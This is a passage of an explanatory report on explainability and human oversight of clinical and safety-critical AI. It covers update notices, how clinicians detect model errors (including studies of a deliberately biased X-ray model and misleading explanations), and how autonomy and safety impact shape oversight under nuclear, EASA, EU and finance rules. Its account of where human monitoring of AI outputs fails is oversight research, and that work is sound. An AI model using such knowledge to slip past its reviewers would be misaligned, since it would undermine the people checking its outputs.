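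The labelling should describe the version the user has, including changes made only at that site. The FDA advises against mentioning changes that have not yet happened, because they could confuse people. If a device must carry a unique device identifier (a code that identifies the product), each new version needs a new identifier. An investigator can then find out which version was running when a patient came to harm.

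FDA officials said in a webinar (*Final Guidance*, 2025) that they had expanded the advice on labelling after public commenters asked for more detail. Baumhardt, a regulatory consultant, notes in *Small Change* (2025) that manufacturers should also plan any training users need. King & Spalding add that manufacturers should describe how users will receive the results of real-world monitoring.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the current edition of the guidance also covers how to inform users and is still non-binding. But according to the guidance transcript published by Innolitics, the 2022 law lets the FDA require labelling for safe use as a device changes, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

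These recommendations would give the head of clinical safety and the auditor much of what they need, but they would help the nurse less because they largely let the manufacturer decide which changes need more than a line in a version history. She is unlikely to read the labelling during a shift. Ferrario and Hatherley explicitly reject a changelog entry or a PDF in a repository as a form of notice in emergency care.

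Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The instructions must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance. These requirements, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, do not yet apply.

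Article 13 is addressed to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For the ward model, the hospital would learn from the instructions to expect quarterly retraining. If the instructions listed the old figure for patients over 75, they would have to be updated with the new one. But the article does not require anyone to notify the nurse when the April version arrives. Ferrario and Hatherley consider the Act too coarse for this purpose, because it mainly determines when a change needs a new assessment, and many permitted changes still affect how people should use the outputs.

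Microsoft's voluntary design guidelines advise developers to limit disruptive changes and to tell users when a system adds or updates its capabilities. A developer could follow the second guideline by announcing new features and still not mention that retraining had made the model worse for older patients.

### Whether people read and understand notices

Studies of whether clinicians read or understand AI update notices are hard to find. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future research to test how different notices affect people's use of a system. The case for notices therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence.

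*Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on software that checks health predictions from wearable devices by asking the wearer questions, cites earlier research showing that health-care providers routinely overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in clinical software, including warnings about drug interactions. A doctor may read a warning and have good reason to override it, so these rates don't show how many alerts went unread. But people who see many irrelevant alerts get used to dismissing them, and may also dismiss an update notice on the same screen.

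Update notices should be much rarer than these alerts. A nurse who uses five systems that each change quarterly would get 20 notices a year if the hospital reported every update. In the migraine study in *Project Hermes*, the software detected 47 signals worth asking about over 60 days, a rate its developers considered manageable. If the nurse's systems changed every week, she could get 260 notices a year. The threshold for reporting a change matters most for systems that change often, and a hospital with quarterly updates can set it low without sending too many notices.

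The content of a notice also seems to matter. In Solomon and colleagues' grid game, a well-chosen demonstration helped people more than a bare notice of a change. A nurse may therefore learn more from seeing a few patients whose scores had changed than from a date and a version number.

A hospital could test its own notices with little effort. For the April update, it could send half of its wards a plain message that the model had changed, and the other half the nurse's notice with its figures and examples. Staff could then compare how often nurses in the two groups checked patients over 75 whose scores were below 60. Counting acknowledgements would not show which notice worked better, because a nurse can acknowledge a notice without changing what she does.

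## Can people judge whether an output is plausible?

A nurse who has read the update notice still has to decide whether to believe each patient's score. She cannot check the score against the outcome, which has not happened yet, so she has to judge whether it fits what she knows about the patient.

### Plausible, correct and faithfully explained

An output is plausible if it fits what an informed person knows about the case, and correct if it matches the facts. A plausible output can therefore be wrong. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, whether the output is right or wrong.

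Suppose a woman of 84 arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe. Her heart is failing, but a model that reads chest X-rays gives pneumonia as the likely cause. This is plausible because pneumonia is common at her age. The software also displays a saliency map, which highlights her bones instead of her lungs. The map is faithful to how the model works, because the model recognises old people by their thin bones and predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to have this bias.

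If the woman did have pneumonia, the same output would be correct, but the model would still have reached it for a bad reason. A doctor who looks only at the diagnosis has little reason to doubt it. To notice the problem, the doctor has to look at the map and know that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia. A less faithful method might have coloured the woman's lungs instead, and a doctor would probably have found that map more convincing.

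### Checking as detection

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She catches 30 errors, misses 20 and raises 95 false alarms. She is six times as likely to flag a wrong output as a right one, but right outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so only 24% of her flags mark real errors.

Her results depend on how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and on how suspicious an output has to look before she flags it. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell them apart as

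d′ = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of right outputs flagged),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53.

If the software adds an explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the output is right or wrong, the reviewer becomes more willing to accept outputs but no better at telling which are right. The table compares this kind of explanation with an informative one, which makes errors easier to recognise.

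| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Right outputs flagged | 10% | 3.7% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 95 | 35 | 95 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.12 |

With the persuasive explanation, the reviewer raises 60 fewer false alarms but misses 10 more errors. Her total mistakes fall from 115 to 65, which would look like a success in a study that counted only mistakes. But patients are worse off if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely on a ward, because a patient may die if a deterioration is missed, while a false alarm may take up only a few minutes.

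Experiments therefore have to include wrong outputs and report separately how people handle them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct diagnostic advice, so a participant who accepted everything without thinking would get a perfect score.

### Transparent models and missed errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. Their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, reports four experiments with 3,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up an amount for each feature. Some could see these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price.

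The important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it didn't account for how odd that combination is. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and typical US prices, gave the same result. Participants who saw a simple model's workings corrected its mistake less even though they understood the model well enough to guess its predictions better.

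People estimating the prices of ordinary apartments did better with a model than without one, but worse than the model alone. This falls short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people would have done better without its help.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Their participants were members of the public, so the result might not apply to professionals.

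### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

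The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then assessed six patients, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as the model that predicted pneumonia in patients of 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| Predictions | Heat maps | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
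|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost with the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore does not show that the maps helped, but it does not rule out a useful effect, since a gain of 7.2 points would have made up for more than half of the loss.

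The result is more worrying because the maps' flaws were meant to be easy to notice. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice. Clinicians using the biased model lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

The clinicians answered an online survey and could not examine patients. They were also younger than average, and people with more experience of heat maps might have understood them better. A hospital that wants to use heat maps to catch errors would at least have to teach staff what a bad one looks like.

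### Later studies of clinicians

More recent work has found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighted images. The gain from adding highlighted images was not statistically significant.

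*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a study that also added help in stages, as clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had advanced. The model's predictions reduced their errors. The explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model, but their confidence rose. Some may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, which suggests that they used the explanations to judge individual cases.

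*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found more favourable results in 11 of its 57 studies, where clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. One of these studies deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But 3 of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

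Many studies measure trust or satisfaction instead of errors caught. In another of the imaging review's eight stronger studies, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and their preferences may not show which explanation would help them catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

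### When explanations help

Vasconcelos and colleagues define overreliance as agreeing with an AI system when it is wrong. They argue that people do this partly because checking takes effort. People may skip an explanation if reading it is as much work as doing the task. For example, an explanation of an AI system's answer about a text may take about as much effort to read as the text.

In five studies with 731 participants in total, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. On easy mazes, they overrelied on the AI equally with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also overrelied less when they earned more for a correct answer.

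A maze suits this kind of checking unusually well because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. The ward model's explanations don't let people verify its output this way. Repeating a blood test is much quicker than reassessing the patient, but it only checks whether the reading was right, and the model may still have given a correct reading too much weight.

Checking outputs takes a lot of time because most checks find nothing. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a check reveals 60% of those, a nurse has to check about 33 outputs to catch one error. That takes her about 67 minutes at two minutes per check. At 20 seconds per check, it takes about 11 minutes, which she might be able to spare.

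The reviewer also needs knowledge of the case independent of the model. Earlier research cited in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that expertise and domain knowledge greatly affect whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians who treat HIV compared a model's predictions with their own assessments and wanted explanations mostly when the two differed. This saves time, but a doctor who agrees with the model that the 84-year-old may have pneumonia would not open the heat map.

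Even an expert can recognise only some errors. A nurse may well notice that a score of 90 seems too high for a patient who is sitting up and chatting. But she cannot tell by looking at a patient whether a score of 62 should have been 58, although the difference decides whether the patient triggers an alert. If a model predicts events 90 days ahead, the patient may not yet show any sign that would contradict the prediction.

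### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated outputs too much weight and to neglect other evidence. A nurse may act on an alert that the patient's condition does not support, or fail to look at a patient because there was no alert. The second error is harder to correct because nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable, since a nurse who has seen hundreds of correct scores has good reason to spend her time elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance as a choice that depends on the effort of checking and the rewards for it, so a hospital can influence it, for instance by not rewarding nurses for speed alone.

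People can also trust a system too little. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research showing that trust falls quickly after an error and is hard to restore, even once the system performs well again. A nurse who remembers one false alarm may dismiss correct alerts, so training that only warns against overreliance can do harm.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. If the model decides which patients a nurse examines closely, she gets less practice at recognising deterioration, and new nurses may never learn to do it well. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work Gaube and colleagues cite, described this problem in industrial control rooms, where automation left people to take over when something went wrong but deprived them of the practice they needed to do so.

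Suppose the reviewer who caught 60% of errors catches only 40% after three years of relying on the model. She now misses 30 of the 50 errors, as many as she did with the persuasive explanation, but this time because she has become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The hospital may not notice while the model performs well. It could detect the decline by having nurses regularly assess some patients without seeing the score and comparing their results from year to year.

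### Trust learned from an earlier version

Bansal and colleagues tested how people cope when an update changes which mistakes a model makes. In their game, online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's advice or have the computer work out the answer, which always gave the right result but earned them nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting incorrect advice.

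At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice could expect to earn nothing. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made no new errors and failed only on, for example, small blue squares, while for others it added errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

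Workers earned less after the update with new errors than they would have with the old, less accurate version. Workers who got an update without new errors did better than before. With perfect knowledge of Marvin's mistakes, a worker could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before either update and 3.4 cents after. The update with new errors could therefore have raised earnings, but workers had not yet learned when it made mistakes.

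Their results later levelled off again as they learned where the new version failed. Hatherley warns that this relearning period could be dangerous in medicine. It could also last much longer on a ward. The workers found out immediately whether each decision was right, and the updated Marvin made about 11 errors in 75 objects. A nurse who handles 10 scores a shift, 5% of them wrong, would need about 22 shifts to see as many errors, and she would learn from them only if she found out what happened to the patients.

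Nurses have one advantage over the workers in the experiment. Bansal and colleagues assigned the right answers at random so that nobody could become an expert, but a nurse can look at the patient and use what she knows. She should catch some of the new errors this way, but not those that are too small or too plausible to notice.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement first. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 new participants to estimate the prices of all the apartments before introducing the model. This time, people who could see the model's workings were as good at correcting its mistakes as people who could not. The experiment also differed in other ways, such as a shorter training phase, so the early estimates may not account for the whole improvement.

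A nurse could record whether she is worried about a patient before opening the score. If she is worried and the score is low, she has a reason to look again. This takes time for every patient, so a hospital might do it only for those over 75 in the weeks after the April update.

Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that used methods such as making people wait for an explanation. Participants relied less on both wrong and right predictions, whereas persuasive explanations increase reliance on both. Forcing people to think can still be worthwhile when missed errors are much more harmful than false alarms.

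### Warnings about unusual cases and uncertain outputs

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment had 800 participants, some of whom saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message corrected the model's prediction more than the others did, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a significant difference. The message worked by drawing attention to the unusual apartment instead of adding detail about the model.

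A hospital could do the same when a patient's readings form a rare combination. However, the researchers had chosen the apartments and knew what was odd about them. Software on a ward would have to find odd cases itself, and if it flagged one patient in three, nurses would soon ignore the flags.

Software can also show how uncertain an output is, for example by giving a score of 48 with a range from 30 to 66. The nurse could use the range to decide which patients to check first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists confidence signals, relevant explanations and feedback on performance among the features that helped clinicians' trust match a system's ability, but it does not show how much confidence signals help on their own. The vendor has to test the ranges again after each update, since a model can become more accurate on average and still give ranges that are too narrow for some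 patients.

### Planted errors

A supervisor can measure how well reviewers detect mistakes by planting some in the outputs they check. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A hospital should plant the mistakes in past records or on a training screen, because a false score attached to a real patient could cause harm.

If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. The supervisor should include correct outputs in the test, or a reviewer could score well by flagging everything. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, because a reviewer who notices a blood pressure of 900 may still accept an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia in an 84-year-old.

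Explanations can be tested in a similar way. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions of the inputs in 10 cases and gave clinicians the faulty explanations without telling them about the shuffling. Experts first made sure that none of these explanations fit a rare but possible case. If clinicians become as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

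### Practice after an update

People learn a model's weaknesses by seeing its mistakes, so a hospital can show them some of those mistakes on past cases. Before the April version goes live, each nurse could work through 30 old records, seeing the new score, deciding what to do and then learning what happened to the patient. The vendor can find suitable records by running the old and new versions on the same patients, as it does to calculate a compatibility score.

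A mixture of records with new errors and randomly sampled records would work better than 30 of either kind, as long as the trainer says that errors are much more common in the exercise than on the ward. If all 30 records contain new errors, nurses may conclude that the April version is useless. If all 30 are a random sample and 5% of outputs are wrong, a nurse will see only one or two errors, and perhaps none of the kind that the update introduced.

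Bansal's game suggests that people adjust through feedback, but the workers got that feedback only after the update was in use. A hospital could test practice before an update the same way it would test its notices, by giving it to only half of its wards. It could then compare how many errors the nurses in each half catch in the first month and how many correct scores they reject.

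## How autonomy and safety impact set the level of explainability

A common proposal is to set the level of explainability by a system's autonomy and safety impact. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person checking its output first, and safety impact is the harm its failure could cause. The level of explainability covers who needs an explanation, what kind, how much and by when. Explanations, update notices and practice sessions take staff time, so a hospital cannot require as much of this work for a program that orders stationery as for one that warns staff when patients are dying.

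### The argument

The case for the proposal runs as follows.

1. The more harm a wrong output could do, the more evidence people need before they rely on it.
2. The more autonomously a system acts, the less chance people have to check its outputs.
3. An explanation supplies evidence about whether an output is right.
4. The required level of explainability therefore rises with both safety impact and autonomy.

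The link between harm and evidence is the easiest to defend. Suppose acting on a correct output gains 1 unit of benefit, acting on a wrong one costs H units, and ignoring the output costs C units. Acting is worthwhile if the chance p that the output is correct satisfies

p > (H − C) / (H + 1).

If ignoring the output does no harm, a person should be at least 90% sure of it before acting when H is 9, and 99% sure when H is 99. If ignoring it does 50 units of harm, the 99% threshold drops to 49%. The harm of a failure therefore has to be weighed against the harm of doing without the system. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed container for handling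 dangerous material. The risk that the AI damages the container may be negligible compared with the radiation that workers avoid.

Operators usually have less chance to check a system's decisions when it is more autonomous, but the time they have also matters. If a program reschedules next month's maintenance by itself, an engineer still has weeks to object. Doctors treating a stroke may have no time to question a program's advice, even though it only makes recommendations.

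How much explanation people need also depends on how well they already understand the system. A reactor protection system acts without human approval when readings pass set limits. It follows fixed rules, and the three regulators note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of most nuclear systems and readily notice when one behaves incorrectly. Such a system needs little explanation during use, despite its autonomy and importance to safety.

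The weakest premise is that explanations supply evidence. Heat maps did little to help clinicians notice a biased model, and reliability tests supply evidence without any explanation. An explanation also helps only someone who can still act on it, so explaining an output at the time has little use if the system's autonomy removes the chance to check it.

The total amount of evidence people need rises with safety impact and autonomy. The amount of explanation an operator needs during use also rises with safety impact, but it rises with autonomy only while the operator still has time to intervene. When greater autonomy removes that time, other people need more evidence before the system goes into use and more records afterwards.

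### Four regions in nuclear regulation

The three nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy, which gives four regions.

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | Informs or assists a person's decisions |
| Two | Minimal or none | Makes decisions under supervision or alone |
| Three | Could be significant | Informs or assists a person's decisions |
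| Four | Could be significant | Makes decisions under supervision or alone |

In region three, which might include a system that helps engineers maintain safety equipment, a person can verify each output before anyone acts on it. A missed error could still significantly affect safety, so the regulators want a robust verification process. In region four, which might include AI that optimises a reactor's control and protection, a person might be able to verify an output in principle but not within a reasonable time. The AI then has to work properly, or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

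The regulators tie scrutiny of the whole system to these regions. They do not claim that region four needs more explainability than region three, and they consider it currently infeasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Their document sets no requirements or official guidance, and they make no claim about how to quantify the risk in each region. The document is better support for the premises about harm and time than for the conclusion about explanation.

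One of their examples shows how easily people can underestimate safety impact. An AI system analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine to determine whether staff can do less maintenance. A failure appears to have little effect on safety because the turbine is not part of the reactor's protection. But less maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine shutdowns, which could shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems.

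Suppose these shutdowns rise from one every two years to one a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The expected rate of failures doubles from one in 20,000 years to one in 10,000. An explanation of the AI's advice would not show this increase. It might correctly cite three years without wear on a part, and that might convince a maintenance engineer. Someone also has to assess how wrong advice would affect the rest of the plant.

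### When an explanation comes too late

A live explanation is one that an operator receives while she can still change what happens. It can prevent harm only if

t(notice) + t(read) + t(check) + t(act) < t(harm),

where the left side adds up the time she takes over each step and t(harm) is the time until a wrong output does damage. Suppose a nurse takes 60 seconds to notice an alert from the ward model, 20 to read which readings drove it, 180 to repeat a blood pressure measurement and 60 to call a doctor. That makes 320 seconds, so the explanation can help if the patient has ten minutes.

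Now suppose the hospital connects the model to a pump that changes the dose of a blood-pressure drug 30 seconds after a new score. The explanation comes too late to stop the change, but the nurse could still use it to decide whether to reverse it. Live explanation is therefore still somewhat useful when an action does harm slowly or is easy to undo. But if the nurse supervises 60 pumps that each change the dose every ten minutes, she has 10 seconds per change, half the time she needs to read one explanation.

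At this point she needs to know when and how to take over. A message saying that the model has lost its blood pressure signal and that she must set the dose by hand is more useful than a list of how much each input contributed. The three nuclear regulators advise designers to decide how the person or the AI will recognise that the person needs to intervene, how control will pass to the person, and when it can return to the AI.

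Assurance then depends more on evidence gathered before release. Developers can spend weeks studying explanations that a nurse has no time to read. They might find that the model raises the dose whenever nobody has recorded a blood pressure for an hour, and correct this before any patient is harmed. But the regulators do not think testing alone can provide enough assurance for most AI systems, because complex systems have too many internal states. They also point out that nobody has a method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. If the model adapts, evidence about one version can quickly become obsolete.

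Output limits can make up for some of this uncertainty. A conventional device could block any dose above a fixed maximum and any change of more than 5% in ten minutes. Engineers can analyse such a device much more fully than a neural network, so the hospital can rely on the limits instead of the model. This works only if every output within the limits is tolerable, and a dose that suits one patient may be too high for another. Dose limits also don't protect against missed alerts, so the hospital needs an independent safeguard for those, such as regular observations by nurses.

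Sometimes no safeguard is good enough. The regulators accept that failure may have consequences so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI. More explanation during use would not make it easier to justify if nobody had time to act on the explanation.

### EASA's levels of AI

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out in more detail how explanation should vary with autonomy. It divides AI in aviation by how much authority the system has.

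| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments the user's own abilities | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned in advance to help the user reach a goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal, with tasks changing hands as needed | Oversees and can override |
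| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Has no part in the operation |

At Level 2B, for example, the system might manage an aircraft's speed during descent while the pilot controls its attitude (its orientation in the air).

EASA considers existing guidance on interface design sufficient for Level 1A. It introduces principles for explaining outputs to users at Level 1B and adds further objectives on human factors at Level 2, reasoning that users become less aware of the logic behind decisions as systems gain authority. This follows the argument that more autonomy calls for more explanation, and it makes sense at Level 2 because the user must be able to override the system at any time. But if a pilot had only two seconds to override it, the system would in practice be closer to Level 3.

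EASA defines explainability as providing understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes what users need from what engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need. A pilot wants to understand and anticipate the system's actions, while an investigator wants a very detailed view of its inner workings.

Several of EASA's explainability objectives concern the validated boundary. The system should indicate its confidence in its outputs. It should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its developer guarantees performance, and whether its outputs stay within performance limits. A manufacturer could meet these objectives without telling a pilot why the system recommended a particular route, so EASA separately asks for methods that explain the model or its outputs. It gives saliency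 maps and similar techniques as examples and expects better ones to emerge.

The objectives on records cover what live explanation does not. Recording should start automatically by the time the system begins operating and continue until it stops. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find when communication between the system and its user broke down. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash. Operators also use these records to monitor daily safety, and manufacturers use them to detect drift. For an adaptive system, the record would also have to identify the system's version.

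EASA does not accept every level of risk in exchange for better explanations. Aviation engineers assign parts of a system a development assurance level, from A for the most critical functions downwards. In 2024, EASA said it would initially reject applications with AI components at level A or B if the models learn from examples with correct answers. For models that learn without such answers, it would accept only level D. EASA cited a lack of operating experience and of mature ways to meet some objectives.

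EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and EASA told the trade publication Halldale that it would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework classifies systems by their authority and also uses safety impact to adjust assurance. It bars models in certified settings from learning during operation, so developers must retrain them offline and release new versions through a controlled process.

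In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent altogether, and live explanation may be of little or no use to them.

In a conference paper, EASA (2026) ties the assurance effort to safety risk and to "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". Reliance is a better measure than formal authority, because a pilot may accept every recommendation from a Level 1 system without checking. EASA adds that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. An inspector who uses AI to find possible cracks in photographs of parts may need little explanation if she also tests every part with ultrasound. If she tests only the parts the AI marks, nobody checks the rest for cracks the AI missed.

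### The pilots' objection to opaque systems

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects the idea that regulators can adjust transparency to the degree of risk in safety-critical aviation. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority.

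The association rightly notes that if investigators cannot trace how a system produced a dangerous output, they may not know how to prevent the next one. It also worries that a system may give invented answers outside its intended operating conditions without any alert to the user. A pilot who had learned to trust the system would then have little warning.

But a complete ban would also exclude the crack-finding tool, even if an inspector tested every part herself and the tool occasionally pointed out a crack she had missed. The objection is much more convincing for systems that act without anyone checking their outputs. Even then, investigators could use records of inputs and outputs to trace what happened without fully understanding the model. Whether that is enough depends partly on how well output limits and independent systems can contain the next failure.

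### Proportionality in EU law

Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures for high-risk systems to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The rule, like the nuclear regulators' regions, applies to more than explanation.

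Article 14(4) deals more directly with explanation. It requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A nurse needs a stop button to act on a correct interpretation, but she may use it badly if she cannot interpret what the pump is doing.

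The Act does not specify how much explanation a given level of risk and autonomy requires. One provider might offer attributions for every score, while another might offer a confidence warning and a stop button, and both could argue that their measures were proportionate. The reference to context matters because a ward with fewer staff at night may need different measures than it does during the day. Article 14 is among the duties for high-risk systems that do not yet apply.

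### Risk tiers in finance

In finance, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators require more explainability for riskier uses of AI. A bank would have to explain less about a tool that helps staff search documents than about a model that decides on loans. Higher standards would typically apply where customers or regulators need an explanation, or where a wrong output could have serious financial consequences. Autonomy and safety impact therefore don't cover every reason for explaining an output, since an applicant who is refused a loan may be entitled to know the grounds even if the refusal endangers nobody.

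Many existing guidelines also give complex models a higher risk rating, and some count poor explainability as part of complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that the strictest demands for explanation then apply to the models least able to meet them. A regulator could avoid some of this circularity by first setting the required level of explainability based only on how the model will be used, and then asking whether the model can meet it.

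Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow a model that is not explainable enough if the shortfall is limited, the regulator considers how risky the use is, and the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. They would also require the bank to provide safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, closer monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme situations. For uses with a large potential impact, the bank should be ready to stop the model quickly.

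An error in a model that calculates how much capital a bank must hold could leave the bank without enough money to absorb losses. Regulators could therefore allow opaque models for only some kinds of loan, or impose a stricter output floor, which is a minimum set as a percentage of the standard method's result. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million and an opaque model calculates €60 million. With a 70% floor, the bank must hold €70 million. An 85% floor raises this to €85 million, which limits the reduction to €15 million even if nobody can explain the model's result. Like the limit on the drug pump, a stricter floor reduces the harm from an unexplained error but doesn't help anyone find the error.

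Safeguards are harder to assess when the model comes from another company. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by UK regulators in which half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. US and Japanese regulators let banks adjust their validation when they lack full information about a third-party model, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

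### The ward model in all four regions

The ward model could belong in any of the nuclear regulators' regions, depending on what the hospital does with its scores.

| Region | Use of the score | What the nurse needs | What others need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Selects past cases for staff to discuss | The main drivers, on request at the meeting | The supervisor needs a general account of the model at her yearly review |
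| Two | Automatically books an extra routine check for some patients | The reason for the booking, before she does the check | The supervisor needs monthly figures on who gets extra checks |
| Three | Alerts the nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor | The main drivers, any input warnings and relevant changes since the last version, within seconds of the alert | The supervisor needs a comparison of versions before each release |
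| Four | Changes the dose of a drug through a pump | Immediate warning of a fault and instructions for taking over | The supervisor and regulator need evidence and output limits before release, and investigators need full records after an incident |

Even in region two, which might seem to need hardly any explanation, the supervisor needs the monthly figures to notice indirect effects. For example, if the extra checks take up several hours of nursing time each night, other patients may wait longer for help, much as less turbine maintenance can put demands on a reactor.

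The vendor's engineers need detailed explanations in regions three and four while they can still correct the model. In region four, the nurse may also want to read why the pump changed the dose after she has made the patient safe, so that she can report a problem or explain the treatment to the patient.

The hospital's current use of the model belongs in region three when the score reaches 60, because a nurse looks at the patient before anyone acts. If the score is below 60 and the nurse does not look because there was no alert, the score alone in effect determines that the patient waits, which puts this use in region four. These patients need a nurse who visits regularly whatever the score, or another system that can detect deterioration independently. More detailed explanations of the alerts would not help them, because their scores trigger no alert.

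### Misclassification and growing autonomy

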